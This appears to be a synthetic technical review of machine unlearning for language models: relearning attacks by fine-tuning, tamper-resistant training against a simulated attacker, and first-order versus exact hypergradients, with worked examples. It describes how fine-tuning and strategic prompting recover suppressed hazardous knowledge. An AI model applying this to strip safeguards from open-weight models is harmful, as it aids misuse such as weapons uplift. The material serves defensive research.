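# Gradient-based machine unlearning and relearning: first-order approximations versus exact hypergradients

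## Unlearning, relearning and training against a simulated attacker

Machine unlearning aims to remove something from a trained model, either the influence of particular training data or a body of knowledge that the model picked up from many sources. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. Training sets these weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes a loss measuring how badly the model predicts its training text and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Most unlearning methods for language models also use gradient descent, but with a different loss. An attacker can use it too, because fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small dataset, often brings the removed knowledge back. Researchers call this relearning. Some methods try to prevent it by simulating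 the attack. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the fine-tuning fails. Finding the exact adjustment takes a lot of computation, so most methods approximate it, and it is unclear how much resistance to relearning is lost as a result.

### Reasons for unlearning

Researchers first pursued machine unlearning for privacy reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and researchers often interpret this as covering models trained on that data too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this interpretation as still open to debate. Discarding a whole model because one person out of thousands asked for deletion would be extreme, so researchers looked for ways to remove only that person's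 data. Copyright disputes over training text, including *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, gave developers another reason to pursue unlearning.

Methods that simulate an attacker mostly address a different concern, which is hazardous knowledge in open-weight models, such as expertise that would help someone build a biological weapon. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the developer loses control at release. Users can delete a safety filter, and fine-tuning can often easily undo protections added after the main training run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Restricting access to the weights helps only until they leak, as the weights of Meta's Llama did. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, concluded from that leak that defenders should expect weights to become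 generally accessible and should build a last layer of defence into the weights themselves.

At least one developer has carried out the attack on its own model. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The researchers used reinforcement learning with web browsing and coding environments, a heavier attack than the plain supervised fine-tuning that is usually simulated.

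### Retraining and its approximations

The cleanest way to remove data is never to have trained on it. Call the full training set $D$, the data to remove (the forget set) $D_f$, and everything else (the retain set) $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", therefore define exact unlearning as a match between distributions: the procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on $D_r$ would. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie close together,

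$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, D_f),\ \mathrm{Train}(D_r)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on everything, and the researcher chooses the measure of distance and the tolerance $\tau$. The yardstick is a retrained model in both cases.

Retraining meets the exact definition by construction, but *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls it computationally intractable for large language models. Simpler models allow shortcuts. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards, so a deletion request requires retraining only on the shards that held the data. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reviews this line of work and finds that exact methods do not scale to large neural networks.

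Developers of language models instead start from the finished weights $\theta$ and change them with a modest number of gradient updates. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, give the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The retain loss $\ell_r$ is typically the ordinary prediction loss on text whose content the model should keep, in practice a sample unrelated to the target. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model does worse on the forget set, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much damage to the rest of the model the developer will accept in exchange for forgetting. In the simplest version, $\ell_f$ is the prediction loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so minimising the objective raises that prediction loss. This is called gradient ascent, or gradient difference (GradDiff) when combined with the retain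 term. (A "high forget loss" reported after unlearning refers to the prediction loss before the sign is reversed.) *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and tends to wreck unrelated abilities, while fine-tuning on the retain set alone can leave the forget set's influence in place. A popular alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the forget examples as answers that the model should disfavour.

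For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is a stand-in, because nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's grasp of virology. Developers instead collect texts from the domain and test the result on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Yoon and colleagues object that a lower WMDP score, with no retrained model to compare against, shows suppression of a capability, and they would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion of a precisely specified dataset. The objection is fair, and most work with simulated attackers counts as suppression by their definition. The distinction matters in practice because suppressed material can be recovered. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting,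 then revealed the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. None of the gradient-based methods that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed up to the middle of 2026 matched a model retrained without the forget set.

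A high forget loss after training does not show that the knowledge is gone, because it measures the model only at its current weights, which an attacker can change. Suppose the loss on the forget set is shaped like a bowl that curves a thousand times more sharply in one direction than in another, and the attacker picks the step size that suits the steep direction. A single gradient step then undoes unlearning that moved the weights in the steep direction, but if unlearning raised the loss by the same amount in the flat direction, a hundred steps undo only about a tenth of the displacement. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) ties the difficulty of relearning to the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, though its analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have. Ordinary unlearning seems to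 move real models in something close to the steep direction. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the methods tried in hundreds of small experiments raised the forget loss, but relearning typically brought it straight back down.

### The two-level problem

If the trouble is that an attacker will move the weights, the defender can measure the loss where the attacker ends up. Let the attacker start from the released weights, $\phi_0 = \theta$, and take $T$ fine-tuning steps with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $L_{\text{att}}$, usually the prediction loss on the material they want back:

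$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

The attacked weights $\phi_T$ depend on where the attacker started, so write them $\phi_T(\theta)$. The defender then looks for

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{out}}\big(\phi_T(\theta)\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{ret}}(\theta).$$

The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ is low when the model still lacks the knowledge after the attack. The retain loss applies at $\theta$ itself, since ordinary users run the model as released. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that without the retain loss, the defender could solve the problem by overwriting the weights with noise. This would give excellent tamper resistance, meaning that the safeguard survives changes to the weights, but the model would be useless. The paper's objective averages the outer loss over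 several kinds of attack, because the defender cannot know which one an attacker will use.

Training alternates between an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the defender copies the model and fine-tunes the copy, the simulated attacker, for $T$ steps. In the outer loop, the defender computes the hypergradient, which is the derivative with respect to $\theta$ of the outer loss at the attacked weights, adds the gradient of the retain loss, and updates $\theta$. In the simplest scheme, the defender then discards the copy and starts again from the new weights. Computing the hypergradient requires differentiating through all $T$ of the attacker's steps. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that simulating an attacker helps because naive unlearning may leave the relevant circuits dormant, where backpropagation (the algorithm that computes gradients) cannot locate them. Fine-tuning the copy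 would reactivate these circuits, so that the defender's gradient can continue to erase them.

The two-level problem differs from classical adversarial training, in which an opponent picks the worst perturbation within a fixed bound. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a method called PATCHER, drops the bound because fine-tuning every weight can move a model far from its starting point. In the two-level problem, the opponent is a specific fine-tuning procedure, and the displacement $\phi_T(\theta) - \theta$ is whatever $T$ steps of it produce. An attacker who changes the data, the learning rate or the number of steps reaches different weights, for which the objective offers no guarantee.

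The number of steps also represents the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes for about 500 steps. They exclude attackers who can use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since those attackers could build a model without safeguards anyway. Henderson and colleagues set a similar standard, that an attack should require so many resources that the attacker would rather start from scratch.

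Exact unlearning would not meet that standard by itself. A model retrained without the forget set has not been trained on the material, but it can still learn it from the attacker's fine-tuning data, perhaps quickly, because of what it has already learned. The AI Security Institute's work on protein models partly supports this. Filtering out hazardous data before training was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is therefore a separate goal from deletion, and in this respect harder to achieve.

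### Meta-learning in reverse

The two-level form comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that pick up new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the method known as MAML. For each of many training tasks $i$ with loss $L_i$, MAML takes one or more gradient steps from shared starting weights, for instance

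$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

with step size $\alpha$, and then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the sum of the losses $L_i(\theta_i')$, measured on new examples after the step. The search is for a starting point from which a little training goes a long way; the paper describes the outcome as a model that is "easy to fine-tune". Finn and colleagues tested it on regression, on image classification from a handful of examples, and on reinforcement learning. They also remarked that the update requires a gradient through a gradient, and compared it with a first-order approximation that leaves the extra computation out. The choice between exact and approximate gradients is thus as old as MAML.

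Henderson and colleagues, including Finn, applied the idea in reverse. If training can choose starting weights based on how the model behaves after fine-tuning, a defender can choose weights that make fine-tuning harder instead of faster. Their outer loop raises the loss on a harmful task after adaptation and keeps the loss on a desired task low. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the goal in ordinary meta-learning is to find starting weights close to optimal on the test tasks, whereas the defender wants weights far from optimal.

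The reversal makes the problem harder in three ways that affect the gradient. A MAML user can make fine-tuning at test time match the inner loop, but an attacker has no reason to do so. A defence also has to hold for hundreds of steps, whereas MAML aims to succeed within a few, and each extra step lengthens the chain of derivatives in the hypergradient. Finally, prediction loss cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so if a defender simply negates the attacker's loss, the resulting objective has no lower bound and training may diverge.

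### Three meanings of "order"

Papers in this area use "first-order" and "second-order" for three different things, and some papers involve more than one of them.

For the hypergradient, "order" refers to how the defender differentiates through the attack. The exact derivative involves the attack Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the attacked weights with respect to the starting weights, which depends on second derivatives of the attacker's loss. The first-order approximation replaces this matrix with the identity, so it applies the gradient of the outer loss at $\phi_T$ directly to $\theta$.

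An optimiser's order refers to the information it uses to turn a loss into an update, and Lang and colleagues classify optimisers this way. Zeroth-order methods compare values of the loss at nearby points, first-order methods such as the widely used Adam follow the gradient, and second-order methods such as Sophia also estimate curvature. Lang and colleagues find that lower-order optimisers often make unlearning harder to undo, though their work does not involve a simulated attacker. The choice of optimiser is independent of how the hypergradient is computed. A defender can use Adam with the exact hypergradient, which includes second derivatives, or Sophia with the first-order approximation.

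"Second-order unlearning", finally, is a name for methods that grew out of influence functions, a tool for estimating how a trained model would differ if some of its training examples had counted for less. Give every example a weight of one, and retraining without the forget set amounts to setting the forget examples' weights to zero. Influence unlearning skips the retraining and extrapolates from the original model with a Taylor expansion, which leads to a single update:

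$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} \approx \theta_o + H^{-1} g_f.$$

Here $\theta_o$ is the vector of original trained weights, $g_f$ is the gradient of the loss summed over the forget set, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss summed over all the training data. Replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix would make this one step of gradient ascent on the forget set. The inverse Hessian lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones. Jia and colleagues noticed that the formula has the form of a step in Newton's method, a standard second-order optimiser. They built SOUL by replacing the single step with many updates from Sophia, which estimates only the diagonal of the Hessian because inverting the full matrix for a language model takes too much computation. The Hessian in influence unlearning describes the training loss at the model's own weights,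 whereas the Hessians in the hypergradient describe the attacker's loss along the path of the attack.

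## What the exact hypergradient contains and what the first-order approximation drops

If a defender shifts the released weights slightly, the attack starts and ends at different weights. Some shifts remain almost entirely after the attacker's fine-tuning, and others disappear within a few steps. The exact hypergradient weights each direction by how much of a shift in that direction remains when the attack ends, while the first-order approximation treats every shift as if it remained in full. The difference depends on the curvature of the attacker's loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, and for a simple loss it can be calculated by hand.

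### Differentiating through the attack

The simulated attacker starts at $\phi_0 = \theta$ and repeats the step $\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi_t)$. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\phi_t$ with respect to $\theta$. Before the attack begins the two are equal, so $J_0 = I$. Differentiating the attacker's step with the chain rule gives

$$J_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, J_t, \qquad H_t = \nabla^2 L_{\text{att}}(\phi_t).$$

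The Hessian appears because the attacker's gradient depends on the current weights. A small shift $\delta$ in $\phi_t$ changes the next gradient by about $H_t\delta$. The attacker subtracts $\eta$ times that change, which leaves a shift of $(I - \eta H_t)\delta$. After $T$ steps the attack Jacobian is therefore

$$J_T = (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0).$$

Write $g = \nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_T)$ for the outer gradient at the attacked weights. By the chain rule again, the hypergradient is the transposed attack Jacobian times $g$. Hessians are symmetric, so transposing only reverses the order of the factors:

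$$h = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\phi_T(\theta)) = J_T^\top g = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1) \cdots (I - \eta H_{T-1})\, g.$$

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) derive the same product for MAML in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. They describe the first-order version as treating the inner-loop gradients as constants, which turns every factor into the identity, so the defender computes $g$ instead of $h$.

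Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, object that the first-order approximation "completely disregards the training dynamics". This is fair for their problem, in which an attacker corrupts the training data and the approximation sets the effect of the data on the trained weights to zero. It is slightly too harsh here, because a defender who uses the approximation still runs the whole simulated attack and measures $g$ at the end. The approximation omits how starting from different weights would have changed the attack's path.

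Nobody needs to build $J_T$ itself, which for a model with a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries. The defender can start from $v_T = g$ and work backwards,

$$v_t = v_{t+1} - \eta H_t v_{t+1},$$

until $v_0 = h$. Each step takes one product of a Hessian with a vector, and automatic differentiation computes this for a small multiple of the cost of an ordinary gradient. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use a recurrence of this kind for optimisers such as Adam too, by including the optimiser's running averages in the state along with the weights. The difficulty for large models is mostly memory, because the calculation visits the attacker's intermediate states in reverse order.

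### A worked example

Take a model with two weights and the attack loss

$$L_{\text{att}}(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(9\phi_1^2 + 0.1\phi_2^2\right).$$

The curvature is 9 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, everywhere. With $\eta = 0.1$, each attack step multiplies a shift in the first weight by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and a shift in the second by $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. After ten steps the multipliers are $0.1^{10}$ and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. Suppose the outer gradient at the attacked weights is $g = (1, 1)$, so that the defender would gain equally from lowering either weight there. Then

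$$h \approx (0.0000000001,\ 0.904), \qquad g = (1,\ 1).$$

The first-order update points 45 degrees away from the exact one (a cosine of about 0.71), so a small step in its direction lowers the outer loss only about 71% as much as an exact step of the same length. Half of the first-order update's squared length lies along the first weight, where the attack shrinks a shift of 1 to a ten-billionth. This wasted movement can also do harm, because the released model keeps the full shift.

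*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* measures such discrepancies by the relative gradient error,

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert \hat g - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $\hat g$ is whatever the defender uses in place of $h$. In the example $\hat g = g$ and $\sigma \approx 1.11$. An error below 1 guarantees that a small enough step along $-\hat g$ lowers the outer loss. To see why, square both sides of $\lVert \hat g - h \rVert < \lVert h \rVert$ and cancel, which leaves $\hat g^\top h > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat g \rVert^2$. The inner product is then positive, so the two vectors lie less than 90 degrees apart.

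The first-order step can still lower the outer loss when the relative gradient error $\sigma$ is above 1, so $\sigma$ is hard to interpret without the cosine. This happens in the example, where the inner product is 0.904. Part of the error there comes from length alone. Multiplying $g$ by 0.45 would reduce $\sigma$ to 0.71 without changing the direction, and a defender can do that by choosing a smaller outer learning rate. With an outer gradient of $(1, 0)$, the exact hypergradient would be $(0.0000000001, 0)$, which points in the same direction, but the relative gradient error would be about ten billion.

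The first-order approximation can also get the sign wrong. If the curvature along the first weight is raised to 15 and the attacker takes a single step, the multiplier is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, because the attacker overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. Raising the weight before the attack now lowers it afterwards, so a first-order step along this weight raises the outer loss, and $\sigma$ is 3. With two attack steps the multiplier is 0.25 and the sign is right again, so the approximation would help when the simulated attack had an even number of steps and hurt when it had an odd number. The attack still converges, because gradient descent on a quadratic loss does so as long as the learning rate times each curvature stays between 0 and 2, and here that product is 1.5 along the first weight.

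### When the first-order step still lowers the outer loss

On a quadratic attack loss, the Hessian is the same matrix $H$ at every step, so $J_T = (I - \eta H)^T$, where the superscript $T$ is a power. If $\eta$ times every curvature is below 1, all eigenvalues of $I - \eta H$ are positive, and so are those of $J_T$. A first-order step of small size $\beta$ then changes the outer loss by about $-\beta\, g^\top J_T\, g$, which is negative whenever $g$ is not zero. The step therefore reduces the outer loss, although much of the update can have little effect on it. The curvature condition holds in the example with curvatures 9 and 0.1 but not in the one with curvature 15.

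In a neural network the Hessian changes along the path. Each factor may still have only positive eigenvalues, but the factors need not commute, meaning that their order affects the product. A product of such matrices can turn a vector by more than 90 degrees. Two steps are enough. Keep $\eta = 0.1$, and let the attack loss at $\phi_0$ have curvature 9 along the second weight and none along the first. At $\phi_1$, let it have curvature 9 along the diagonal $(1, -1)$ and none along $(1, 1)$. For an outer gradient of $(1, -2)$,

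$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.35 \\ -0.065 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product of $h$ with the outer gradient is $-0.22$, so the first-order step raises the outer loss, even though the learning rate times the curvature never exceeds 0.9.

If the attack is short or gentle enough, a sufficiently small first-order step must lower the outer loss. When no curvature along the path is larger than $M$ in absolute value, $J_T$ differs from the identity by at most $(1 + \eta M)^T - 1$ in spectral norm. The guarantee holds when this bound is below 1, which is the case whenever $\eta M T$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict for long attacks. Over 500 steps, the budget that Tamirisa and colleagues considered,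 it requires $\eta M$ to be below about 0.0014.

### Danskin's theorem

In one setting, dropping the Jacobian costs nothing. Classical adversarial training, which protects image classifiers against small changes to their inputs, also has an inner problem and an outer problem. The attacker searches a set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises a loss $f(\theta, \delta)$, and the defender minimises the result, $V(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} f(\theta, \delta)$. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 allows the defender to differentiate as if the attacker's choice were a constant:

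$$\nabla V(\theta) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, \delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the maximiser. The best perturbation does shift when $\theta$ changes, but since it was already the best choice, a small shift within $S$ has no first-order effect on the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out the conditions. The set $S$ must be compact, which for vectors means closed and bounded, and it must not depend on $\theta$. The loss must have a continuous gradient in $\theta$. The perturbation must be a true maximiser, and the only one if the formula is to give a full gradient.

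To carry this over to fine-tuning, let the attacker perturb the weights by any $\delta$ in a fixed set, and let the outer loss be the negative of the attack loss, so that minimising the attack loss maximises the outer loss. If the attacker finds the $\delta^*$ that maximises the outer loss over the whole set, the gradient of the worst-case outer loss is $\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta + \delta^*)$, which is exactly the first-order formula.

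Fine-tuning does not meet these conditions, since the attacker follows one path from $\theta$ rather than searching a bounded set. The outer loss also often differs from the negated attack loss. PATCHER, for instance, fine-tunes the copy on harmful responses and measures the outer loss on safe ones. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also searches a set that might not be compact, in its case a set of probability distributions, so it proves a version of the theorem under other assumptions. Even when the theorem applies, the defender gets a useful gradient only if the boundary of $S$ stops the attacker before it reaches a minimum. The loss depends on $\theta$ and $\delta$ only through their sum, so the gradient at a minimum in the interior of $S$ is zero.

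Approximate inner solutions can cause problems even in classical adversarial training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a suboptimal perturbation yields an outer gradient of zero, so training stalls. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, but finds that adversarial training generally works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

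Solving the inner problem exactly may not be enough either. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) show by counterexample that a step against the gradient at an optimal perturbation can increase the worst-case loss. The 2017 paper had derived from Danskin's theorem that such a step always reduces it. The problem arises when several perturbations tie for worst. Suppose two tie, with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. A step of size $\beta$ against $(1, 2)$ lowers the loss for the first perturbation by $5\beta$ but raises it for the second by $3\beta$, so the worst-case loss rises. A step against $(1, 0)$ would lower both. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction that does better early in training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For one common type of network, though, the ordinary method still performs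 better, and they report that current theory cannot explain why.

The first-order approximation can still be good when the theorem does not strictly hold. An example is the earlier problem with curvatures 9 and 0.1, with the same attack starting from $\theta = (1, 1)$ but with the negated attack loss as the outer loss. After ten steps the first weight is almost zero, and so is the outer gradient in that direction. The first-order hypergradient is about $(-9 \times 10^{-10}, -0.0904)$ and the exact one is about $(-9 \times 10^{-20}, -0.0818)$. Their cosine is 1 to many decimal places, and $\sigma$ is about 0.11, compared with 1.11 before. Dropping the Jacobian causes the most error when the outer loss still has a nonzero gradient in directions where the attack has already converged, which cannot happen when the outer loss is the negated attack loss.

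### Why the exact hypergradient vanishes

Suppose the attack loss has curvature $c$ in some direction, with $\eta c$ strictly between 0 and 2. Each attack step multiplies a shift in the weights along that direction by $1 - \eta c$, which is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the shift shrinks towards zero as the attack goes on. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, the attacker ends at the same minimum from any start. The attack Jacobian then goes to zero, and so does the hypergradient. This is correct, because small changes to the starting weights don't change where such an attack ends.

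*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) illustrates the same effect in ordinary meta-learning. On a task that is easy for gradient descent, two starting points lead to nearly the same result after two steps. The choice of starting point matters much only on a hard task. This is harmless in meta-learning, since easy tasks need no help, but it is the worst case for a defender, because the easy attacks most need stopping and have the smallest hypergradients. A hypergradient near zero may mean that the defence has succeeded or that the attack succeeds from every nearby starting point, and the defender has to check the value of the outer loss to know which.

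The first-order approximation omits the Jacobian, which would shrink the gradient, so it keeps the length of $g$ and the weights continue to move. This can look like progress even when much of the movement is in directions the attacker resets. Many such updates might still help by accident if they carried the model to a region where the attack loss has a different shape, but neither gradient measures that benefit in advance.

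The defender has a better chance with a large network than with a bowl-shaped loss, because many different settings of the weights fit the same data. Along a connected set of minima, the attack loss is flat and the multiplier is 1, so a shift survives however long the attack lasts, and the defender can influence which minimum the attacker reaches. This is useful if the minima differ in outer loss, for example if some fit the fine-tuning examples without generalizing to new questions. If the outer loss is the negated attack loss on the same examples, all these minima are equally bad for the defender, and the outer gradient vanishes along with the steep part of the Jacobian.

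Nichol and colleagues trained first-order MAML on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and varied whether the batch that supplied the outer gradient shared examples with the earlier inner-loop batches. When the batches cycled through a task's data, the method worked well up to four inner steps and got worse from the fifth, where the overlap began. Changing the outer step size did not help. With separate data for the outer gradient, the method kept working well. They suggest that after a few steps on an example, the gradient of its loss contains little useful information. A defender has the same reason to keep the outer-loss examples separate from those the simulated attacker trains on.

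Long products can also become very large. In a direction where the attack loss has curvature $-2$, the multiplier at $\eta = 0.1$ is 1.2, and over a hundred steps a shift would grow about 83 million times if the curvature stayed the same. Engstrom and colleagues computed exact derivatives through standard training routines with respect to settings such as the choice of data, and found that they were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. They attribute this to a lack of smoothness: the derivative changes so fast that it is of little use for predicting the effect of a step of any practical size. They had to redesign the training routine before exact derivatives became useful. An exact hypergradient can therefore be correct at $\theta$ but a poor guide to the defender's next update.

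### First-order MAML in theory and in practice

Meta-learning has used the first-order approximation the longest, though for the opposite purpose. Fallah and colleagues analysed MAML with one inner step of size $\alpha$ and measured convergence by the length of the exact gradient of the MAML objective, which is zero at a stationary point. With large enough batches, full MAML can bring this length below any positive $\epsilon$ in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Their guarantee for first-order MAML does not go below a length of order $\alpha L \sigma_{\text{task}}$, where $L$ bounds the curvature and $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ bounds how far task gradients spread around their average.

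The floor arises because first-order MAML settles where the tasks' gradients after the inner step, $g_i$, average to zero. The exact gradient at that point is the average of $(I - \alpha H_i)g_i$, which reduces to $-\alpha$ times the average of $H_i g_i$. This remaining error is small if the tasks are alike, because each $g_i$ is then close to zero. If the tasks' gradients point in different directions, they can average to zero even when the curvature-weighted gradients $H_i g_i$ do not.

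Fallah and colleagues prove that the two methods converge to different points on quadratic losses, and an example with two tasks and a single weight shows how large the gap can be. Suppose one task has curvature 9 and its minimum at 1, the other has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, and $\alpha = 0.1$. From any starting weight, one inner step on the steep task covers nine-tenths of the distance to its minimum, so a good starting weight is close to the flat task's minimum.

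| Training method | Starting weight it settles on | Combined loss of both tasks after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both tasks | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Full MAML | 0.1 | 0.04 |

First-order MAML lands far from the right answer but still achieves three quarters of the possible gain over ordinary training.

A small matrix factorisation experiment in the same paper agreed with the theory. With exact gradients on 20 tasks, first-order MAML levelled off at a higher error than full MAML. With noisy gradients, the two performed similarly when the tasks were similar, but the first-order version did worse when they were less similar. A third variant, which estimates the curvature term from differences between gradients, does not have this error floor.

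Better sampling does not remove the error. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) bounds the bias of a first-order estimator, and the bound stays above zero even with unlimited inner-loop samples. A positive upper bound does not prove that the bias is nonzero, but the quadratic case shows that it can be.

The first-order approximation usually lost little accuracy on standard benchmarks. Finn and colleagues compared exact and first-order MAML on MiniImagenet, a collection of small photographs. Nichol and colleagues added first-order MAML results on Omniglot, including a 20-way 1-shot task, in which the model must tell twenty classes apart after seeing one example of each.

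| Benchmark | Full MAML | First-order MAML |
|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 48.70% | 48.07% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.11% | 63.15% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 98.9% | 97.9% |

Nichol and colleagues call the methods' performance very similar on all these tasks. That understates the gap on the 20-way 1-shot task, where the error rate rises from 4.2% to 10.6%. *First-order ANIL provably learns representations despite overparametrization* (2023) compares first-order and second-order versions of MAML and ANIL on small networks. ANIL is a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer in the inner loop. The first-order and second-order versions learned the same kind of features, but the second-order versions learned them faster.

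Finn and colleagues were surprised that MAML performed almost as well on MiniImagenet without second derivatives. Dropping them sped up computation by roughly 33%, and they concluded that most of MAML's benefit comes from evaluating the gradient after the inner step. They also pointed out that networks built from ReLUs, which are piecewise linear, are locally almost linear, so second derivatives may often be close to zero. This can only be part of the explanation, as they acknowledge, because squared-error and cross-entropy losses have curvature even when the model is linear.

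Nichol and colleagues give a more detailed account by expanding the gradients in powers of the step size. For a simulated attack of one step, with every gradient and Hessian on the right-hand side taken at $\theta$, the expansion is

$$h \approx \nabla L_{\text{out}} - \eta\, H_{\text{out}} \nabla L_{\text{att}} - \eta\, H_{\text{att}} \nabla L_{\text{out}},$$

$$g \approx \nabla L_{\text{out}} - \eta\, H_{\text{out}} \nabla L_{\text{att}}.$$

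The first-order gradient thus contains some curvature information without requiring a Hessian, because it is evaluated at the parameters reached after the attacker's step. In meta-learning, the inner and outer losses come from random batches of the same task, so the two curvature terms are equal on average and first-order MAML keeps half of their total effect, in the right direction. The terms are also equal when the outer loss is the negated attack loss. For any other outer loss they can differ, and the missing term, $H_{\text{att}} \nabla L_{\text{out}}$, describes how the defender's changes alter the attacker's gradient. The expansion holds only while the step size times the number of steps is small, so it does not hold for ten steps when the learning rate times the curvature is 0.9.

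MAML's record is weak evidence about defence for another reason. When the tasks are similar, first-order MAML converges where each task's outer gradient is nearly zero, so the matrix multiplying that gradient makes little difference. A defender also has a retain loss, and training converges where the gradients of the retain and outer losses balance. With the first-order approximation, this happens when $g = -\lambda \nabla L_{\text{ret}}(\theta)$, where the two gradients may both be large. The exact gradient of the defender's objective at this point is $(J_T^\top - I)\,g$, which can be large if the attack makes $J_T$ far from the identity. In that case, training stops even though the defender could still improve the trade-off between resistance and usefulness.

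### Three sources of error

The defender wants the derivative for the attack that will really happen, and the dropped Jacobian is only one reason why the gradient used in training may differ from it. Let $h_T$ be the exact hypergradient for the simulated attack of $T$ steps, $h_{T'}$ the one for the same attack run for as many steps as the real attacker takes, and $h_{\text{real}}$ the one for the real attack. Then

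$$g - h_{\text{real}} = (g - h_T) + (h_T - h_{T'}) + (h_{T'} - h_{\text{real}}).$$

The three brackets contain, in order, the errors from dropping the Jacobian, from simulating too short an attack, and from simulating an attacker who uses different data or settings. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* bounds the relative gradient error with separate terms for the Jacobian and the missing steps, assuming that the training and test attacks use the same data and learning rate. In its experiments, longer simulated attacks brought diminishing gains. The paper suggests mismatched data as one explanation, because it makes the training and test attacks follow different paths. Computing the exact hypergradient removes the first bracket but doesn't change the other two.

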